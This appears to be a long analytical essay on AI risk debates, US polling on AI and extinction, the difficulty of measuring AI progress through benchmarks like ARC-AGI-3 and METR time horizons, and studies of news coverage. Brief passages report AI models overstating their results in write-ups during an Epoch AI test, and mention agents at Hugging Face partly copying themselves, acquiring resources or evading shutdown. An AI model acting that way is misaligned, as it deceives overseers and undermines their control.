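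The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up study in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The groups remained more than a hundredfold apart after spending weeks on each other's arguments. The organizers had chosen people who disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

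The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would make the worried group somewhat less so, since several years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. The sceptics generally wanted to see harmful behaviour or lethal technology in the real world, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research.

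Participants expected the answer to that question to narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point. That figure is an average over both possible answers, and such averages tend to be small because someone with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. If they did, they should have moved already. A gap will narrow on average only if the two groups disagree about how likely each answer is. A clear yes could still move the sceptics a good deal. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face did some of what the question describes, although OpenAI could still stop them.

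The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years, such as through a large fall in population or a collapse in well-being, and the worried group gave 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. So a good part of the dispute is about when such harm might happen and whether people will have time to adapt. The journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

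Being sceptical about extinction no longer means expecting slow progress, if it ever did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to manage most day-long software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert on the institute's panel gave a 23 percent chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28 percent to slow progress, which leaves 49 percent for moderate progress. One reader objected that the institute had misreported the answers to this question, so the 49 percent figure calls for some caution.

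### Americans are mostly wary

Polls show that few Americans are enthusiastic about AI, so the public is not split between believers in doom and believers in salvation. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent polls, all based on random samples. He left out polls of online volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3 percent when it asked a random sample.

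In Pew's poll of June 2026, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

But the 9 percent depends heavily on that middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, and 53 percent expected more harm than good. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 42 percent called AI good for society and 57 percent called it bad. Polls taken within five months of each other can therefore put the share of Americans who are positive about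 AI anywhere from a tenth to two-fifths, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Roser's title also overstates the case a little. In the same ABC poll, 50 percent said that AI was good for them personally and 49 percent that it was bad, which is a tie within the margin of error rather than a negative majority. Many people evidently think AI is good for them but bad for everyone else.

"Don't know" answers are an even less reliable guide to what people think, because they depend on how a poll is run. Thirteen percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or good. In the ABC poll two weeks later, the two answers about society add up to 99 percent. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, and they can say that they don't know, whereas Ipsos ran the ABC poll online, where respondents could only choose an answer or skip the question.

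*Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults conducted from 12 to 18 October. The share who worried that AI was moving too fast had grown, and the shares who expected it to harm schools and the environment over the next 20 years had risen sharply. Young adults drove the sharp rise. They were also the most pessimistic group in the ABC poll, where 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over.

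### How many Americans fear extinction

The answer can fall almost anywhere between a sixth and three-quarters. Besides the Quinnipiac and ABC polls, there was one that *Politico* commissioned in mid-September, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported. Earlier in the year, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* covered a question about technology in general.

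| What people said in 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| A high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | ABC News |
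| Almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% | The Express Tribune |

People can be very concerned about a risk they think is unlikely. Bengio, for example, thinks that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so he could consistently tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned and tell ABC that the risk wasn't high. Roser takes the 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if "could" means only that it is possible, but it would be wrong to say that three-quarters of Americans expect it to happen.

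When people can compare extinction, the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares write about, with other dangers from AI, they rank it well below several of them. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65 percent a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, about twice the share for extinction. The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also thought immediate harms were more likely. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

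Most people don't want what either camp wants. When *Politico*'s pollsters offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and the most popular, with 47 percent, was to slow down. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped, and that they were hopeful about its use in science. In October, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast. Slowing down is probably the most common position in the country, but it is an intermediate one, so a poll that offers only two options can't measure support for it.

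### A party gap has opened

Since 2023, liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives in September 2026. YouGov polls people who have signed up to its panel, so Roser's warning applies to the exact levels. But the ABC poll, which uses a random sample, found a similar divide, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

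Conservatives had the same three years of news as liberals, but their views ended up where they started. One possible reason is that President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and voters often follow their party's leader. The polls can't show whether he reassured conservatives or whether their views would have stayed the same anyway.

The gap between the parties is modest by American standards. In Pew's June poll, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and about one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party would do a better job on thirteen issues, including inflation and Iran. On AI, 49 percent trusted neither party, the highest share for any issue.

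### Opposing a data center

About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed having one nearby. These opponents and the people who fear extinction shouldn't be counted as one popular movement against AI, because only a third of the same sample saw a high risk of extinction. At least a third of respondents therefore opposed new data centers without seeing such a risk.

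Someone can object to a data center's noise or electricity use while thinking chatbots are harmless or useless. Park reports a sharp rise in the share of people who expect AI to damage the environment, which may explain more of the opposition than any argument about superintelligence does.

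## Why a measured account of AI progress is hard to write and quick to expire

Few people test AI systems themselves, so most opinions about AI depend on someone else's account of what it can do. A measured account includes the test conditions, the date, the failures and the uncertainty, because a writer who leaves them out can mislead readers without writing anything false.

Gathering the facts is slow, partly because someone has to measure how well people do on the tasks used to test AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, made up of puzzle games that come without instructions. Its maker, the nonprofit ARC Prize, first had about 500 members of the public play the games, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. METR has a harder job because it rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. According to its *February 2026 progress report*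 (2026), most of its original tasks took eight hours or less, and rapid progress forced it to build harder ones. Timing three people on a month-long task takes three months of skilled work, and AI companies may release several models in the meantime.

### Uneven abilities

AI's abilities are jagged, meaning it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look similar or easier. A person who can do university mathematics can nearly always count the letters in a word, but an AI that can do the mathematics may fail at the counting. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the European think tank CFG that covers evidence up to early 2025, contrasts AI's success at predicting the shapes of proteins with models that couldn't count the r's in "strawberry".

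CFG recommends judging AI's potential by its peaks, because people can choose to use it where it is strongest. That makes sense for drug research and for some dangers, since an agent that can break into computers does harm even if it fails at simple tasks. But a hospital buying a system needs to know its worst failures, so an account that is fair for one reader may mislead another.

The unevenness follows a pattern, because developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, and this works best when software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In November 2026 METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests for AI. Its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring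 philosophical arguments. METR published these results on 20 November, the day Levent Alpöge released Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who saw only one of the two stories would have formed a very different impression of AI progress depending on which it was.

Models also improve at the tasks they do badly. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

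### Tests that leak and wear out

Once the best models all score close to 100 percent, a benchmark can no longer show which is better. It can fail sooner if its questions end up in the models' training text, because a model may then have memorized answers it could not have worked out. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* repeats the suspicion that this helped GPT-4 score highly on bar exams. ARC Prize guards against such leaks by keeping some tasks hidden and reporting record scores only on those, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains. However, this prevents outsiders from checking whether the hidden tasks are fair.

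Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran into the same problem in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes a test in which it asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI then tried two newer models, which did better but still didn't fully solve the task. The newer models had already seen the human method, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from ability rather than memory.

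### One model, several scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games and 13.3 percent on its public ones. OpenAI's staff studied the failed attempts and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record got too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes switching on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the score on the public games rose to 38.3 percent.

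ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's setup is a better guide to what its customers will get, but ARC Prize's is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

In September the next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. When ARC Prize lowered its reasoning setting, its score with the standard harness fell as low as 17.5 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9 percent to the harness, which is only partly right. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored at most 38.3 percent with similar settings, so the model must have improved a great deal too.

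Some writers handled this well. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, also included the higher result in the full headline, and the programmer and blogger Willison gave both scores and the cost of producing each.

Even with the setup stated, few readers would guess what the percentages measure. ARC Prize scores models on whether they solve the games and on how few moves they need compared with people. It says that humans can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public ones. A journalist could defend either 100 percent or 48 percent as the human figure, and a model that scores 70 percent would look worse or better than people depending on which one they chose.

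### Hours on a test and hours at work

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that, on METR's mostly software-related tasks, the model succeeds about half the time at those that take people about that long. METR's David Rein explains the figure in *47* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. It is easily misread as meaning that the model can work alone for nearly five hours, or do anything a person could do in that time.

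Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. That figure referred to the length of tasks AI could complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by the same amount does not always increase difficulty equally. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

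METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.5's anywhere from about 2 hours to about 11.

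Real work is harder to score than METR's original tasks, because much of it has no answer that software can check. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how well the company's agents did on tasks from its own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did far better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25 percent).

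The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these data show that the famous charts are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the benchmark trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate for the best models of 1 September. He calculates that the horizon for real work was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI, 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes for Google, 177 times shorter.

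Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 percent shortens the horizon enormously. This is why the horizon at 80 percent can be only twelve minutes even though agents succeed at nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. Naam's ratio probably exaggerates the gap between tests and work, because researchers sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could do, an objection Naam himself discusses. They may also assign harder tasks as agents improve. Still, the gap is much too large to ignore, and a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should care more about the 80 percent figure than the 50 percent one.

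### Companies that mark their own work

Only OpenAI could have produced those figures, because only OpenAI can see what its researchers ask its agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, came out on 6 September. It explains that, at the time, an AI system classified whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

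In the same September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, it put the rate of unaided success on four-to-eight-hour tasks at 35 percent. Both statements can be true, because the definition of an intern doesn't specify how often it must succeed or how much help it may get. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the 35 percent figure, which makes its earlier announcement sound less impressive.

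Outside assessors can see evidence that the public can't, but they can't always share it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose this, and added that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

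This may have been the most important measurement of the autumn, since it concerns how close AI is to recursive self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI may well kill everyone, wrote that by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Naam called the redactions irresponsible. Anthropic has a serious reason for them, since details that speed up its rivals could make any danger worse, but they mean that readers mostly can't check the estimate.

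### Two headlines from the same results

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness. With the standard one it scored 70.3 percent, a result from ARC Prize that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An editor could combine these scores with the report on research tasks under this headline:

> OpenAI model gets perfect score on reasoning test as agents double their success at research

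Another editor, with the same documents, could choose this one:

> OpenAI model scores 70 percent on standard reasoning test, and its agents can't finish most longer research tasks alone

Both are accurate. The first leaves out the setup and the failures, and the second leaves out the better score and how fast the agents improved. A measured version might read:

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, with software adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3 percent with the standard software. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Better AI may not explain the whole rise, because OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over. From August to mid-October the agents succeeded at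 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. When Epoch AI asked two slightly older models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, both fell far short.

This is about eight times as long as either headline. It is also duller, and it still doesn't explain what an agent is or how ARC Prize calculates its scores.

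TechRadar gave its article about the OpenAI report several headlines. The social media headline was "AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering" (Udinmwen, 2026). The one for browsers and search engines began "AI agents now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help", and the Apple News one added that humans were "still central to AI development". Each reader probably saw only one of them. The social media headline also overgeneralizes, because the 25 percent figure was for one kind of code and "core software engineering" covers far more.

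### Out of date within months

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize later announced a record of 1.5 percent in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The later scores below come mainly from its leaderboard.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | under 1% | |
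| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

A careful article from early July would have said that people could solve every game and that the best AI systems could barely play. It would have been wrong before the end of the summer. Comparing July's 7.8 percent in the table with September's 99.9 percent is misleading, because the two scores come from different setups. On the standard setup alone, OpenAI's score still rose eightfold in eight weeks.

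CFG's two reports have aged differently. CFG consulted policymakers and experts, looked for more than one source, and warned that some details "may become dated". But as evidence of AI's value at work, it cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which scientists with AI discovered 44 percent more materials. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the study's data. A careful writer can still repeat an unreliable figure, especially in a field where the newest research is the most relevant and the least scrutinized.

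The tools used to measure AI progress also go out of date. In April 2026, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart, the most famous in AI, might soon be obsolete. METR extended the chart that November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

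### August 2025, when progress was supposed to have stalled

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many people were disappointed. That month the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan described an emerging consensus that GPT-5 "wasn't all that great" and that the returns from building ever larger models were shrinking. Krishnan himself thought GPT-5 was amazing, but he welcomed the shift from doom to "realism" and wrote that AI was beginning to feel like regular IT.

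Much of the calm commentary was sensible about how slowly companies change, and productivity figures have since supported that part. But the talk of a stall was badly wrong about what AI would be able to do. On ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle games, OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 percent in May 2025. The best commercial model scored 37.6 percent by 5 December that year, according to ARC Prize, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 percent in November 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reported, based on METR's revised data, that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came fifteen months after GPT-5.

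Part of the mistake was to judge progress by one product and by how far it fell short of expectations. Another part is harder to avoid because benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out. A rise from 60 to 70 percent on a test may reflect a small advance or a huge one, so flattening scores are weak evidence that AI has stopped improving.

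### Forecasts that ran ahead

Enthusiasts have long promised too much, too soon. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, the best result in the Swedish breast-screening trial came from radiologists who used AI. Hinton was right that machines would learn to read scans, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. Six months later, most programmers outside a few AI companies were still writing most of their own code, though his prediction now seems more premature than foolish.

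The *AI 2027* scenario may be too slow by one measure and much too fast by another. Writing on 9 November 2026 about how fast AI is improving inside Anthropic, Mowshowitz said that METR's estimate put reality several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Twelve days later Naam looked at how long a task AI can be trusted with at OpenAI and Google. He calculated that at 80 percent reliability the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times what those companies had recorded.

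### How the forecasters scored

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the early questions from its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts argued about extinction. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. For the results on three well-known benchmarks, the superforecasters had given probabilities of 7 to 20 percent, and the experts 21 to 44 percent.

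These four misses are serious, but they are not independent, because they all stem from the surprising speed of progress in language models. Across all the questions that had resolved, including those on other subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. People who feared extinction were no better or worse at short-term prediction than people who didn't, so neither side can claim a better record from the tournament.

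The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys a large group of experts repeatedly, so that readers can see how forecasts change and eventually score them. Many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040, so it is too early to judge most of the answers. One forecast already looks too cautious. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and that happened about a year later.

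AI companies made the same mistake, even though they have strong reasons to sound optimistic. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The moderate forecasts of 2025 were mostly too low for mathematics, while forecasts of rapid change in ordinary work, such as Amodei's, were mostly too high. An editor who relied on whichever forecaster sounded most reasonable would have misinformed readers about mathematics, ordinary work, or both.

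### Who measures AI, and who notices

Much of the measured work on AI progress comes from four sources. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, draws on more than 100 experts to summarize research on AI's capabilities and risks. Stanford University's AI Index collects data each year on performance, investment and use. The other two sources are METR and Epoch AI, and Epoch AI also tracks computing power.

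An annual report can't keep up with this field. The 2026 safety report came out in February. ARC Prize announced the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on 25 March, and by 2 September, before the next edition, GPT-6 Astra had a near-perfect score on it with the adapted setup. The report's writers had anticipated this problem, and in October 2025 they began publishing shorter updates between editions.

METR's chart is well known. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people on X posting and reposting screenshots of it "to death", and Coast FM wrote that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph". *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. *AI 2027* has had prominent readers too, including US Vice President JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. These anecdotes can't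 show whether the chart or *AI 2027* reaches more people, which would take counts of readers for both over the same months, and counts of people who saw only a screenshot or a video.

The comparison is also imperfect, because the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, relies on METR's work and has called METR's benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Many people therefore first see METR's measurements in an argument that superintelligence is close. MIT Technology Review has noted that people often misinterpret METR's chart because its measures are complicated. A screenshot of the chart also leaves out how METR chose the tasks and what counts as success.

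## What studies of news coverage find

Critics complain that news coverage of AI is extreme, but they disagree about how. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper about the creative economy, blames the media for creating most of the public's panic about AI. It repeats a complaint by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who called AI coverage "sensationalised crap". Rasmus Nielsen discusses the same complaint in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which he wrote when he directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. He reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that reporters are usually too ready to believe what AI companies tell them.

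Studies that count articles don't fully support either side. They find that most coverage is about products, business and fairly immediate harms, and little is about extinction, but that warnings became much more common after the release of ChatGPT. None of the samples runs past June 2026, so they leave out the break-in at Hugging Face and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How to count a newspaper's opinions

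In a content analysis, researchers choose news outlets and a period, collect the articles on a subject, and sort them by fixed rules. Collecting the articles is difficult because keyword searches also return irrelevant ones. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched twelve outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. After they removed the articles that were not mainly about AI, 8,924 remained.

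Coders then record each article's tone and its frame, the angle from which it presents the subject. A story about software that reads X-rays might present it as progress in medicine or as a way for the hospital to save on staff. Researchers code tone and frame separately because both versions could be equally favourable to AI.

Coders' opinions can affect how they label articles, so at least two of them code some of the same articles and compare results. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading because two coders who each label 90 percent of articles "positive" at random will still agree 82 percent of the time. Researchers therefore use measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Coders who each labeled 90 percent of articles "positive" and agreed on 95 percent of all articles would score only about 0.72.

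### Before ChatGPT, mostly business news

The best-known early study came from Nielsen's institute in 2018. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, including Nielsen, found that nearly 60 percent of British news articles on AI were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was positive and had an economic angle. He acknowledges that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI.

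*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, the last year before that boom. Three graduate students coded the articles, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.80. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. Few articles made grand promises, and more described AI as falling short of earlier ones. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

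The slightly favourable balance depends on the choice of newspapers. *The Wall Street Journal* supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and 58 percent of those emphasized benefits, compared with 38 percent at *The New York Times* and 29 percent at *The Washington Post*. If each newspaper counted equally, the balance would be nearly even, with 42 percent for benefits and 40 percent for costs.

Sources made a bigger difference. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product, 71 percent emphasized benefits, compared with 12 percent of the 41 articles that cited nobody with a stake. These groups are small, and the sources may not explain the whole gap. A reporter covering a product launch will probably call the company, while a reporter covering a wrongful arrest will probably call a lawyer, but the two stories would differ in tone no matter whom the reporters called. Reporters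 can also disagree with their sources. At *The New York Times*, 38 percent of the articles that cited only people with a stake still emphasized costs, compared with 7 percent at *The Wall Street Journal*.

This coverage was calm, and it prepared readers poorly for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five months after the sample ended. Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present, and more than half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Vicsek and colleagues point out that such articles can leave readers expecting little to change.

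In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied who gets to speak in news coverage of AI. They analysed 1,588 articles from a quality newspaper and a tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US. The sample ended 13 days before ChatGPT came out. Coders recorded each frame and who voiced it. Journalists voiced 63 percent of the frames. Of the rest, business people voiced 36 percent, scientists 31 percent and politicians 9 percent. The most common frame was progress, usually presented favourably, and the least common was ethics. Scientists tended to appear both in articles that described AI as a salvation or a catastrophe and in articles about its uncertainties and limits.

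When Zai and colleagues then analysed the same articles with software, politicians made up 33 percent of the voices, compared with 3 percent in the hand coding, and journalists' share fell to 15 percent. The progress frame also became mostly unfavourable. The software had counted people whose names were the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were speaking, and reporters rarely name themselves. It also had trouble identifying which side of an argument a passage supported. Many of the larger studies since then have used software, though often newer and better kinds.

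### After ChatGPT, more articles and more danger

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*, rather than the elite newspapers usually studied, most of which charge for access. Software found the sentences about danger, and two people read 400 of them, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after. In the rest, AI was often a defence against the danger, or the sentence was neutral.

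The readers saw only sentences about danger, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how much of all coverage was alarming. The share of articles with at least one such sentence rose more modestly, from 38 to 45 percent. Much of the new worry was about specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague references to "AI risks" also roughly doubled as a share of the danger sentences.

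Roe and Perkins read 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from the first five months of 2023. They described the headlines as "oscillating" between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. This is probably the best evidence for the view that the press covers AI in extremes, but it comes from only one country, at a time when the technology was still new to the public.

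João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they think "drama" describes the coverage better than "hype" does. In this coverage, companies, governments, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and nobody knows how the story will end, but everyone assumes that AI is coming. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks that treating AI as inevitable served the interests of big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who want to resist it. Whether or not he is right, a newspaper can avoid predicting either doom or salvation and still assume, as both forecasts do, that AI is inevitable.

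Later samples show little sign of panic. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. In *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, 18 percent of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 were positive, 5 percent were negative and the rest were neutral. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47 percent of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies were positive, though stories about companies adopting a new tool are likely to be more positive than most.

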